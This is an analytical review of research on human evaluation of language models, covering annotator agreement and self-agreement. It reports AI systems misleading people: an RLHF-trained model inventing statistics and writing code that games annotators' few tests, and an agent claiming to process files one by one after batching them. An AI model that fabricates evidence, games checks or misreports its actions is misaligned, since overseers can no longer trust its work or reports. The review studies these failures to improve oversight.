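Before RLHF, the reading model's wrong answers were often easy to spot. One argument began by defending answer A and ended by supporting B. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The model quoted fragments of the passage that seemed to support its choice, and invented more convincing evidence. In an answer about academic publishing, it made up economic statistics, which an annotator cited as a reason for agreeing.

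Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test an annotator wrote, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of the annotator's tests. In one case, the annotator approved such a program even though it passed only 26.8% of the official tests, but recognized that the earlier model's program for the same problem was wrong, though it passed 58.3%.

The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Annotators who could not follow the code relied on running tests, which the model had learned to pass. They also tended to look for code that reads past the end of a list, a beginner's mistake that the model now made less often.

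This is good evidence that surface cues can mislead people who are paid to be critical. It also shows that a check can become outdated. Writing two or three simple tests was a sensible way to judge the earlier programs but a poor way to judge the later ones, and the annotators had no warning of the change. On the reading task, annotators accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence. The programmers stayed more cautious and mostly reported 75% confidence in the wrong programs they newly accepted.

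### What three minutes allows

A typical QuALITY passage has about 5,000 tokens, or around 3,800 words, and takes 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. An annotator with three minutes can read about a fifth of it, and so has to base most of the verdict on the model's argument and on spot checks.

The annotators' results reflect this. Even before RLHF, they were wrong on more than 40% of reading answers, not far from tossing a coin. After RLHF with the reward model trained on QuALITY verdicts, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than a coin. (Part of this comes from the scoring, which treated "not sure" as a rejection, even of a correct answer.)

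The time limit was the same before and after RLHF, so it cannot have caused the increase alone. It may well have made the increase larger, because someone who has read the whole passage depends less on the argument. The people who set the reference labels had no time limit and could find the answers, so the task was within human ability. The result therefore applies best to hurried annotation. Wen and colleagues point out that developers often collect ratings from untrained users who spend about a minute on each.

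The annotators also saw arguments for only one side. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple ways to help people check a model they knew was usually, but not always, right. In one of their two studies, showing arguments for both answers improved accuracy on the cases where the model was wrong. But none of the methods they tested helped overall, so adding a second argument is at best a partial remedy.

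### The dispute over how the model learned to persuade

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found problems in the experiment's code while trying to extend it, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During RLHF, the code cut each QuALITY passage to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the usual length. GPT-4o, which they used as a judge, rated 86–89% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the passage.

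The model under training therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not check whether it had, which left almost nothing to learn except persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passage. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs. They also had the model reason before it answered. With the reward model based on Chatbot Arena preferences, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

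To isolate the cause, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but what they call reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain the original result, although they state in their summary that it does.

Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as correctness falling while reward rises, whereas Wen and colleagues claimed only that correctness failed to improve. A model stuck near chance might still have been learning to argue better for wrong answers. Only a test with human annotators could have shown whether it was, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that test.

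The version that Chandna and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who defend the flaws in the reward as deliberate. They say the flaws stood in for weak human supervision, since an annotator with a few minutes cannot check a long passage either. They also say that nobody prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and that popular RLHF software often shortens inputs.

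This defence works better for the reward model than for the model under training. A hurried annotator resembles a judge who has seen little of the passage. But hiding nine tenths of the passage from the model that has to answer the question takes away its ability to answer correctly, which a developer would normally try hard to preserve, so it does not simulate weak supervision. The original paper also described its training as standard practice and did not mention the missing text.

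The critique applies less to the programming result. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem statements and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. It seems a more serious problem that passing two easy tests is a very weak reward, and a developer who has the other tests can use them as well.

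None of this affects the finding that people accepted more wrong outputs once the model had become more persuasive. What it puts in doubt is how often ordinary training makes a model persuasive without making it more accurate. The corrected run shows how much depends on that. Its model was wrong on 51% of questions before RLHF and 28% afterwards. Suppose that annotators had accepted those wrong answers at the rates from the original experiment, 46.7% before and 70.2% after:

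before: 0.51 × 0.467 ≈ 0.24

after: 0.28 × 0.702 ≈ 0.20

Annotators would have missed an error on 24% of all questions before RLHF and on 20% after it. Fewer errors would have got past them, even though they would have become much worse at catching the errors the model made.

Model size adds to the uncertainty, because evaluators in late 2026 face models vastly more capable than a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. A stronger model can make fewer errors for people to miss, but it can also argue more persuasively for a wrong answer. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* also observes that real oversight involves detecting harm across many different capabilities, whereas the experiment's annotators judged only whether an answer or a program was correct.

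### Predicting unsafe answers from a model's reasoning

Many newer models write a reasoning trace, often a long one, before they answer. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) had annotators read a harmful request and the model's full trace, then predict whether the final answer would be safe or unsafe. An automated judge supplied the reference labels. The study used open models that often complied with harmful requests because other developers had trained them to reason about mathematics and science.

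The traces could contain evidence of both safe and unsafe behavior. In one example, the model concluded that the request was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the harmful instructions anyway.

Seven computer science graduate students at Brown University, six of them doctoral students, judged 60 traces. One group first received 100 other traces with the correct labels, and the other received only the instructions.

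| Group | F1 | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| With 100 labelled examples | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 0.290 |
| Instructions only | 0.57 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.07 | 0.502 |

Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two annotators. F1 measures how well people find one particular class of item, which in this study was the safe answers:

F1 = 2h / (2h + m + f)

Here h is the number of safe answers that the annotator predicted correctly, m the number of safe answers they expected to be unsafe, and f the number of unsafe answers they expected to be safe.

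The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because up to 75% of the items in the study's data were unsafe. Always predicting "unsafe" could be almost as accurate, though with an F1 of zero. The annotators' F1 scores show that they learned something from the traces, but not much. If 15 of the 60 answers were safe, the averages imply that a typical annotator recognised about 8 of them and wrongly expected a safe answer in about 7 of the 45 unsafe cases, a missed-error rate of roughly 16%.

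The students with labelled examples scored lower on every measure. But the groups had only three or four members, and the differences in F1 and accuracy are smaller than the spread the study reports around each average, so these results don't show that the examples did harm.

The gap in agreement is wider, and interviews suggest a reason. Annotators had picked up on features unrelated to safety, such as the length of a trace or its transition phrases. If different annotators relied on different features, their predictions would diverge.

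The examples also probably did not amount to training. One student found them intuitive enough not to refer back to them, and another spent over an hour on them without finding a consistent strategy. One annotator estimated that studying all 100 properly would take 20 hours, while the appendix gives an estimate of at least 12. The comparison therefore shows what happens when busy people have examples available, which is common, but it is a poor test of training.

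The text itself may have been part of the difficulty. Chan and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations instead of its words. With the same 100 examples, the probe achieved a higher F1 than either group of students or GPT-4.1, which also read the traces. The traces were in clear English and easy to read, but they did not reliably reflect whatever determined the answer.

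This is indirect evidence about safety labelling because annotators can normally read the final answer instead of predicting it. The study includes no older or simpler outputs for comparison, and it covers one kind of failure, compliance with harmful requests, in models that had no further safety training after learning to reason. It is most relevant to teams that use reasoning traces as an early warning.

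### When the text does not contain the answer

On QuALITY, a reader with enough time could find the error. In other cases more time would not help, because the evidence is not in the text. Suppose an auditor tells an AI agent to open fifty files one by one. The agent agrees, processes all fifty in a single batch, and reports that it has finished. An agent that had followed the instruction might write the same report, so the auditor would need the tool-call log, an automatic record of the agent's actions, to tell them apart.

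*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the required procedure in all ten sessions but followed it in none.

Shin then asked ten volunteers without special expertise to read the text of 29 matched session pairs and sort them into genuine, partial and false compliance. The main analysis excludes one volunteer who had information about the tool calls. The other nine agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance (Fleiss' kappa = 0.130). The agent had complied in 15 of the 29 items, and the majority of raters recognised none of them.

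That last result is less damning than it sounds, because it shows that raters failed to recognise good behaviour and does not measure how many errors they missed. A rater who distrusted every agent would also have scored zero out of 15 while catching every violation.

Random guessing could also produce a score of zero fairly easily. When nine people guess at random among three categories, five or more of them will choose the correct one about 14% of the time. If a majority means at least five of the nine, random guessers would score zero out of 15 in roughly one experiment in ten.

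Six language models that judged the same items did better, averaging 40–53% correct and reaching 60% at best. Shin compares this with the 33% expected from random guessing among three categories, but a judge who called everything compliant would have scored 52%, because 15 of the 29 items were compliant. Given that baseline and the small number of items, these figures do not establish whether the text held any useful signal.

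The theoretical argument begins from a standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality:

I(B; f(Y)) ≤ I(B; Y)

B is what the agent did, Y is the text it wrote, and f(Y) is any label a reader derives from the text. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The inequality means that no reader, human or machine, can get more information about the agent's behaviour from the text than the text contains.

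This puts a ceiling on accuracy. If a share *p* of the agents that write a given text have complied, the best possible reader of that text is right with probability

max(p, 1 − p)

For example, suppose that 30% of the agents that write "I have read each file individually" have done so. The best policy is to distrust every such claim, which is right 70% of the time, and more skill, time or training won't improve on that. Skill helps when the texts differ in ways that reveal which agents did the work. An agent that claims to have read fifty files but describes only forty has probably skipped some, and a careful reader will notice.

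Shin goes further and concludes that no observer, "present or future", can detect the gap from text alone. This conclusion needs Shin's extra assumption that the difference between what the agent actually did and the best possible prediction of its behaviour from the text is statistically independent of the text.

For a yes-or-no outcome, assuming that the remainder is independent of the text is very close to assuming the conclusion. If compliance is scored as 1 and non-compliance as 0, the best prediction from the text is the probability of compliance, *p*. The remainder, which is the outcome minus this prediction, is 1 − *p* if the agent complied and −*p* if it did not. Because these values change with *p*, the remainder can be independent of the text only if *p* is the same for every text, so that the text reveals nothing, or if every text shows with certainty whether the agent complied.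 Real transcripts probably fall between these extremes, and how much they reveal should be measured case by case.

When the text lacks the evidence annotators need, they have not fallen behind in any useful sense, and hiring better ones would waste money. They need to see other evidence, such as logs of the model's tool calls. In Shin's experiments, automatic scoring of these logs was at least 95% accurate at separating compliance from non-compliance. As developers turn chatbots into agents that act through tools, more of what evaluators want to know is likely to lie outside the text.

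### Where people have coped well

Some people can still identify text written by newer models. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes an experiment in which annotators judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 non-fiction articles. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, then among the strongest commercial models. The majority vote of five people who often used such models for writing was wrong on one of the 300 articles. They had no special training or feedback, and outperformed most of the automatic detectors in the comparison.

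This is evidence that people can learn about models without being told when they are right. It also suggests that some of what they learn carries over from one model to another, since the same five people recognised the output of several models from different companies.

People who recognise AI writing may still miss its mistakes, because signs of AI authorship can recur throughout an article, while a wrong dosage may appear only once. Training also tends to remove the errors that annotators spot. But annotators have less reason to mark an answer down for sounding like an AI, so that style can persist from one model to the next.

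A control condition in the RLHF experiment comes closer to the work of a safety annotator. Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a perfect reward, given to the reading model only for choosing the right answer and to the programming model only for passing every test. Annotators then judged the outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Both models had become more accurate, and the missed-error rate rose far less than under the flawed rewards. On the programming task, annotators became more confident, and their confidence more closely matched whether the outputs were correct.

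The reading half of this result is less encouraging than it looks. The reward ignored the model's arguments, so the model never learned to write convincing ones, and annotators often answered "not sure". A commercial chatbot that chose the right answer more often would probably also argue well for its remaining mistakes. The programming half doesn't have this weakness, and people there could still judge a model's work after it improved.

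Training of this kind requires an answer key, such as a full set of tests. Developers have one for many programming and mathematics problems, but seldom for questions about harm.

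## What do agreement studies show over time?

Evaluation teams usually track agreement instead of accuracy because there is no answer key for harm. If annotators were falling behind, they might agree with each other less often with each new generation of models, or one person might label the same output differently a few weeks later. Researchers have published many figures for agreement between people, but almost none can be compared fairly across years. Figures for self-agreement are rarer but easier to interpret, and they suggest that much of the apparent disagreement between people is inconsistency within each person.

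### Agreement on safety labels since 2022

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, an early study from the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers try to provoke the company's models into harmful replies and had other workers rate how successful the attempts were. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built BeaverTails, a large collection of safety labels, from crowd workers' judgements of a small open model's answers. Han, Rao and colleagues (2024) had three people label each item in the test set for WildGuard, a safety classifier.

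Two studies cover newer kinds of output. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a smartphone. Two professionals from the internet industry saw the user's request, the screen and the agent's next action, then labelled the action safe, unsafe, or a failure to do anything useful. In *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), three annotators scored reasoning traces and final answers from 1 to 5 on each of twenty safety principles, with a 4 or 5 counting as unsafe.

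| Study | What people judged | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2022 | Whether an attempt to provoke harm succeeded | Crowd workers | Fleiss' kappa 0.32 |
| BeaverTails, 2023 | Whether an answer was safe | Crowd workers | 82% |
| WildGuard, 2024 | Whether a response was harmful | Three per item | Fleiss' kappa 0.50 |
| *BabelSafe*, 2026 | Whether a response broke a given rule | Ten per item, recruited online | 72.6% match with the dataset's label |
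| Mishra and colleagues, 2026 | Whether a response was harmful | Two | 92.6%, kappa 0.66 |
| Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026 | Unsafe score on any of twenty principles, reasoning traces | Three | Kappa 0.62 |
| Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026 | The same, final answers | Three | Kappa 0.68 |
| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | A phone agent's next action, ordinary cases | Two professionals | 86.1%, kappa 0.78 |
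| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | The same, borderline cases | Two professionals | 85.0%, kappa 0.75 |

The studies in the table differ in too many ways to show whether annotators are keeping pace with models. The kappas more than double between 2022 and 2026, a period in which models became far more sophisticated, but this is weak evidence that annotators are improving faster than models, just as a fall would be weak evidence of a decline.

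One difference is that Tang and colleagues' annotators had three labels to choose from, which makes chance agreement less likely. If two people agree on 86.1% of items and use three labels equally often, chance agreement is one third and kappa is 0.79. With two labels used equally often, the same agreement gives a kappa of 0.72, or less if one label is rare.

The figures also measure different kinds of agreement. The *BabelSafe* figure is how often individual annotators matched a label set by language models, which averaged 81.6% across all item types. The BeaverTails figure from three years earlier is almost identical, but it measures agreement between crowd workers. The similarity is not meaningful, because two annotators could both miss the *BabelSafe* reference label and still agree with each other.

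The choice of items may matter most. *BabelSafe* used the same recruitment rules and instructions for four types of item, with 20 items of each type in each of 13 language settings. People matched the reference label on 88.1% of simple requests, 82.8% of requests disguised as professional or bureaucratic enquiries, 82.8% of requests with added text meant to fool a safety filter, and 72.6% of responses near the boundary of a rule. The researchers had discarded every item on which fewer than four of five language models agreed, which probably removed some of the items that people would have found hardest.

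Agreement doesn't always fall when researchers choose harder cases. Tang and colleagues' annotators agreed almost as much on borderline cases as on ordinary ones. But the study had only 40 borderline cases, and the 95% confidence interval for kappa on those cases runs from 0.57 to 0.91, which doesn't rule out a large drop.

Some researchers do not aim for high agreement. For DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings from over a hundred people on each of 350 conversations, so that others could study how judgements vary between social groups. Low agreement in DICES reflects the dataset's purpose as much as the raters' skill. A team that wants consistent labels would instead train its annotators, tighten the guideline and drop contested items. These steps raise agreement without making annotators better at spotting a new kind of failure.

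No published study appears to have had the same annotators use the same guideline to label the safety of outputs from successive generations of models. The RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues held the task fixed, but it covered one round of training and measured accuracy on reading and programming questions.

### Comparisons within a single study

The study closest to a fixed comparison concerns conversation quality. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to compose dialogues, then had models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 supply the next line at each point. Five annotators rated each line on how closely its content and style matched the human writer's, and on whether it was a reasonable continuation. The instructions were the same for every model, and annotators did not know where a line came from.

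Subasic and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.33. Agreement was highest on two sets of control lines, one of random replies and one of human replies that GPT-4o had reworded. They describe agreement as consistent across the real models. Models can therefore become much more capable without people agreeing less about them, at least on this task.

This task is easier than much safety annotation, however. The annotators compared two short texts with the human writer's line in front of them, whereas a safety annotator often has to notice an error with nothing to compare it to. Subasic and colleagues give no kappa for each model, so the "consistent" agreement could include a modest decline. Newer models' lines were also not always better or harder to judge. People rated GPT-4o's lines below GPT-3.5's, apparently because GPT-4o's were wordier and less engaging.

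*Chain of Risk* compares how well annotators agree when they rate the safety of reasoning traces and of final answers. The same three people scored both using the same rules and agreed less on the traces, with a kappa of 0.62 rather than 0.68 and identical scores 81% of the time rather than 84%. Li, Hou and colleagues attribute this to the traces being longer and messier. That would fit the worry that newer kinds of output are harder to label, since exposed reasoning is a recent feature. But the comparison covers only 80 texts in total, and the 0.06 gap in kappa could easily come from which texts were sampled.

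### Two longer records from outside safety

Research on machine-written text compares model generations more cleanly, although it measures accuracy rather than agreement. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August et al., 2021) asked crowd workers whether a person or a machine had written a series of stories, news articles and recipes. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was its successor, GPT-3, which is about what guessing would achieve.

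Even the earlier figure shows little skill, and that small advantage over chance disappeared within one generation of models. If workers recognised the source of some texts and guessed the rest at random, an accuracy of 57.9% means that they recognised about 16% of the texts, since 0.16 + 0.84 / 2 = 0.58.

Clark and colleagues then tried three quick forms of training: detailed instructions, annotated examples, and pairs of human and machine texts side by side. The best of these raised accuracy on GPT-3 to 55%, but the gain was not significant across all three kinds of text. The workers often cited grammar, spelling or style to explain their choices, but GPT-3 handled these well enough that they no longer helped distinguish its text from human writing.

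This is the clearest case of people doing worse on the same task as models improved, but it covers only crowd workers with minutes of preparation. The frequent ChatGPT users described earlier identified text from much stronger models almost perfectly, and Jain and colleagues (discussed in the next section) found that people improve with practice. An annotator who cannot tell that a machine wrote a text may also still easily label blatantly dangerous advice in it.

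Machine translation has a longer record, because researchers have compared systems every year at the WMT conference. In 2018, a team at Microsoft reported that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators compare the system's work with human translations. The translators showed no significant preference when judging the accuracy of isolated sentences, but they preferred the human version when judging whole documents.

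The translation system's remaining faults were often invisible in a single sentence. For example, it might translate a name differently from one paragraph to the next. Judging sentence by sentence had worked well enough for earlier systems, because most of their sentences contained errors that were visible without context. The evaluation now missed faults, even though the judges were experts, because they saw too little of the text.

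Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, found a similar problem with the judges. They had professional translators mark and grade every error in the output of leading systems from the 2020 conference, with the surrounding document in view. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking and put human translations clearly ahead of machine ones. Some automatic metrics matched the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

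The conference has since changed its methods. In the 2024 competition, reported by Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, annotators highlighted each error before giving a score, which makes it harder to give a high score based on a general impression. The field's experience suggests that a labelling method can stop working as systems improve, and that people can fix it. It is unclear which fix mattered most, because Freitag and colleagues changed the annotators, the instructions and the amount of context together. Translation is also easier to evaluate than safety, because a professional who knows both languages can check a translation against the original. Experts on harm have no such reference and often disagree.

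Researchers in both fields discovered the problem when they knew the right answer, as with authorship, or when they brought in people who knew more or could see more of the text. They did not discover it through falling agreement.

### The same person, weeks later

Comparing a person's labels with their own earlier labels avoids several of these difficulties. If someone labels an item twice using the same guideline, neither the item nor the guideline can explain a change in the label. Yet researchers who label text seldom do this. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported self-agreement, over half of them on machine translation. Most of the 56 repeated items within the same session, so people may have remembered their first answers.

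In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had native German speakers who were fluent in English label 96 short texts as hateful or not, then label them again two to eight weeks later. The annotators were given a one-sentence definition and two examples. Half the texts were in German and half in English, and in the second round half of them appeared in the other language. Of the 28 people who finished both rounds, the results cover the 22 who also correctly labelled every clear-cut hateful text that the researchers had mixed in to check attention.

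When a text reappeared, these people gave it the same label 74.5% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.49. Self-agreement was higher for texts that reappeared in the other language (76.9%) than for those that reappeared in the same language (72.3%). One would expect the opposite if people had been recalling their earlier answers, so memory probably contributed little.

Individual scores ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. The lowest score is strange, because someone labelling at random would match their earlier answers about half the time. This person probably did not mix up the two options, since they passed the attention checks in both rounds. A large change in threshold would fit better, such as calling nearly everything hateful in one round and only the blatant cases in the other. An error in matching the records would also fit. Without this person, the average rises to about 77%.

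### How much noise a single label carries

A simple model shows what 74.5% means. Suppose that an annotator has a settled view of each text, and that on any occasion the label departs from that view with probability *e*. The two labels match if neither departs or if both do:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.745

Solving for the smaller value of *e* gives

e = (1 − √(2 × 0.745 − 1)) / 2 = (1 − 0.70) / 2 = 0.15

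About 15% of an annotator's labels differ from the label that person would usually give, so the annotator would be only 85% accurate even if every usual label were correct. Taking the majority of three labels, given by the same person on separate occasions, would reduce the rate of differing labels to about 6%.

The model also helps to explain disagreement between people. Two annotators with identical settled views would still match only 74.5% of the time, because each has noise of their own. If their settled views differed, they would match 25.5% of the time, when exactly one of them departed. Any two of the 22 annotators actually matched on 64.2% of texts. If *d* is the share of cases in which their settled views coincide, then

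0.745d + 0.255(1 − d) = 0.642

which gives d = 0.79. On this reckoning, people held the same settled view about four fifths of the time. They disagreed on 35.8% of labels, but 25.5% would have clashed even if everyone had held the same views. An evaluation team that saw only the 64.2% might rewrite its guideline to resolve a conflict of values, when most of the disagreement came from individuals who would not have agreed with themselves.

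These calculations assume that noise is the same for every text, which is certainly false, because annotators have no doubt about some texts. Abercrombie and colleagues found that the texts on which people disagreed with each other were mostly the ones on which they also disagreed with themselves, with a correlation of 0.62. At the extreme, annotators could be perfectly consistent on 49% of texts and choose either label with equal probability on the other 51%. Self-agreement would still be 74.5%, but the average probability of a departure would be 0.255. When noise varies between texts, 0.15 is therefore the lowest average that fits the data.

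The 0.15 figure also cannot apply to every output in an ordinary safety evaluation. An annotator who mislabelled 15% of all items at random would call at least 15% of outputs unsafe even if the model were flawless, and evaluators routinely report lower unsafe rates. The noise must be close to zero on plainly harmless outputs, such as an answer about cooking. The figure describes contested material such as this hate speech, where labels are least reliable.

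Closer supervision may also reduce the noise. Abercrombie and colleagues knew of only one comparable result, from an earlier study of abusive language in which expert annotators relabelled items with a self-agreement kappa of 0.89. Pooling labels also helps. The majority label of the 22 annotators was the same in both rounds for 88.4% of texts, which is a clear improvement on 74.5% but lower than one might expect from so large a group. When opinion on a text is evenly split, a few people changing their answers can reverse the majority.

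### Noise or a change of mind

A safety evaluation team can average out random noise in labels by collecting more of them, as long as the annotators' underlying views are stable. If those views drift in one direction, later labels will be biased in that direction, and collecting more of them will not correct the error. Having an annotator label the same item a second time is not enough to distinguish noise from drift, because a mistake and a change of mind can both produce a different answer.

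Steady drift should lower annotators' self-agreement more after eight weeks than after two, while noise should lower it by the same amount at both intervals. Abercrombie and colleagues saw no further decline after two weeks, which favours noise as the explanation.

The evidence is weak, however. If people's settled views reversed on 1% of texts each week, six additional weeks would lower self-agreement by about 3 points. Individual scores in the study had a standard deviation of 15.7 points, so a comparison between 11 people with a short gap and 11 with a long one would have a standard error of nearly 7 points. Drift at that rate would go unnoticed in eight weeks, but over a year it could reverse hundreds of labels per thousand.

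*Consistency is Key* describes two earlier studies that did find a decline in consistency as the interval between annotations grew. In a 2010 experiment by Li and colleagues, people matched words in a sentence to words in its translation, and their consistency fell steadily as the interval increased from one week to two weeks to a month. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) also found more inconsistency after a few days than after a few minutes. Fading memory could explain the second result, but it is a less natural explanation for the first, where the decline continued into the fourth week.

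### Can self-agreement explain why people disagree?

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond hate speech. They recruited crowd workers in the United States to label 50 items for each of four tasks, and brought them back after two weeks. Sixteen workers completed everything. Two of the tasks required social judgements about whether a text was offensive and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective. The other two required linguistic judgements about whether one sentence followed from another and whether an expression referred to something.

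| Task | Agreement between people | Self-agreement after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

The overall 74.2% is almost the same as the 74.5% for hate speech, but the researchers deliberately picked items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. People would presumably have been more consistent on a random sample. The match between the two numbers is therefore partly a coincidence and does not establish that people contradict themselves on a quarter of everything they label. The comparison between tasks is more informative. Social tasks were not consistently less stable than linguistic ones, and people changed their labels slightly more often on logic than on offence.

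The researchers had hoped to use both kinds of agreement to diagnose items. They proposed what they call a reliability-stability matrix:

| | People disagree with each other | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Each person is consistent** | Subjective: people hold different but stable views | Straightforward |
| **Each person is inconsistent** | Ambiguous or difficult, or careless labelling | Systematic errors, or values that have changed |

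Comparing annotators' agreement with one another and with their own earlier judgments is attractive for safety work. If annotators disagreed about a joke but each kept the same judgment over time, a team would know that they had different values and that rewording the guideline wouldn't unite them. If each annotator wavered, the team could clarify the guideline or supply missing context. The team could look for drift where annotators agreed with one another but contradicted their earlier judgments, since this would happen if their values all shifted together.

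The experiment did not support the matrix. Two postdoctoral researchers classed each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their classes had no significant relation to where the items fell in the matrix (p = 0.26). But the researchers had trouble agreeing before they settled their differences by discussion, with kappas ranging from 0.47 on sentence logic to 0.02 on reference. A test against such uncertain classes was unlikely to confirm the matrix even if it were sound.

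The sample was also too small to place items precisely. With sixteen annotators, self-agreement on a single item has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Many items must have landed in the wrong row by chance, and the 9% in the corner for changed values may not reflect any changed values. For now, teams can use self-agreement to measure how noisy their labels are, but not to identify the cause of the noise.

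### When agreement falls during a long project

Agreement sometimes declines from week to week in long labelling projects, even though the type of material stays the same. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) is a study of three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. They labelled 65 tweets in a training round and then seven batches of 500, while their software recorded the time of every label.

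Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. This version of kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of available labels, so with five labels, those values correspond to agreement on about 94% and 68% of comparisons. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which is conventionally considered excellent. Most papers report only a single overall figure, which would not show the decline.

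The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet.

| Time between the first and last student's label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| An hour to a day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The gap here is between different people's labels, so it does not by itself show that their standards drifted apart over time. A student with stable standards would give a tweet the same label on Monday as on Friday. A delay alone should therefore not create disagreement, and something that accompanies the delay must be responsible.

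The order of the batches may explain the link between longer gaps and lower agreement. The average gap between students was less than a day in the first two batches and over twenty days in the seventh. Tweets with short gaps therefore came mostly from early in the project, when the students were fresh from training and had recently discussed their disagreements. Agreement dropped most sharply in the fifth batch, which coincided with the tests and deadlines at the end of an academic quarter. Tiredness or distraction could explain both the scattered working hours and the poorer agreement.

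The students may also have worked side by side. Already in the first batches, they were spending less than 20 seconds on a typical tweet, so all three could label the same tweet within a minute of each other only if they were at almost the same place in the batch. This happened 901 times. The software hid each student's labels from the others, but it could not stop them from talking. Agreement of about 98% is also very high for tweets in which, as the researchers note, irony often blurs the line between a neutral statement and a negative one. There is no direct evidence that the students conferred, but if they did, the early figures overstate how well they agreed independently, and part of the apparent decline is due to the end of conferring.

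Abdulmumin and colleagues favour declining engagement as the explanation. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, as someone might when not paying attention. Their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. But these later averages are close to what an attentive annotator would produce, which is about 1.6 if tweets arrived in random order with the mix of labels in the finished dataset. A batch with somewhat more neutral tweets would lengthen the runs further.

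There was little support for two other explanations. Agreement was almost the same for short and long tweets, and for clearly Setswana tweets and those that resembled another language, so the later tweets were probably not harder in those respects. The students sped up over time, but mostly before agreement fell, and they were no faster on tweets they disagreed about.

Drift is still possible, because most of the disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", and a student who gradually became stricter about what counts as negative would produce that pattern. No student labelled the same tweets twice, so the published analysis cannot show whether anyone's standard changed. Comparing tweets with short and long gaps within the same batch would at least separate the effect of the gap from that of the calendar date. The study does show that agreement can fall by a third in about two months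 with no new model involved. An evaluation team that saw such a fall during a project might easily attribute it to the latest model release.

### Identical replies, different scores

People also contradict themselves when they rate chatbot replies, and developers train reward models on this kind of rating. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries talked to various models and scored their replies. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored. In 136 of those pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100.

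In 44 of these cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were identical, but the scores differed by 35 points on average and by 90 at most. One person greeted a model with "Hello", received the same friendly offer of help three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

The 44 cases can't show how often annotators agree with themselves, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The 20% rate for near-duplicates is more informative, though small differences in wording might justify some of the changes, and context may explain others. People in PRISM scored several models' opening replies side by side, so an ordinary greeting might score high next to a poor reply and low next to a charming one. That would be a reasonable way to compare models, but it makes the score a poor measure of the reply on its own.

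Ghafouri and colleagues use ideas from opinion research to interpret the inconsistencies. They class 25 of the 44 cases, including the greeting, as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference and gave a number because the task required one. They class another 14 as preferences that people made up on the spot, depending on what struck them at the time. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. These classifications rest mostly on the researchers' reading of the content, since nobody asked the raters what they were thinking.

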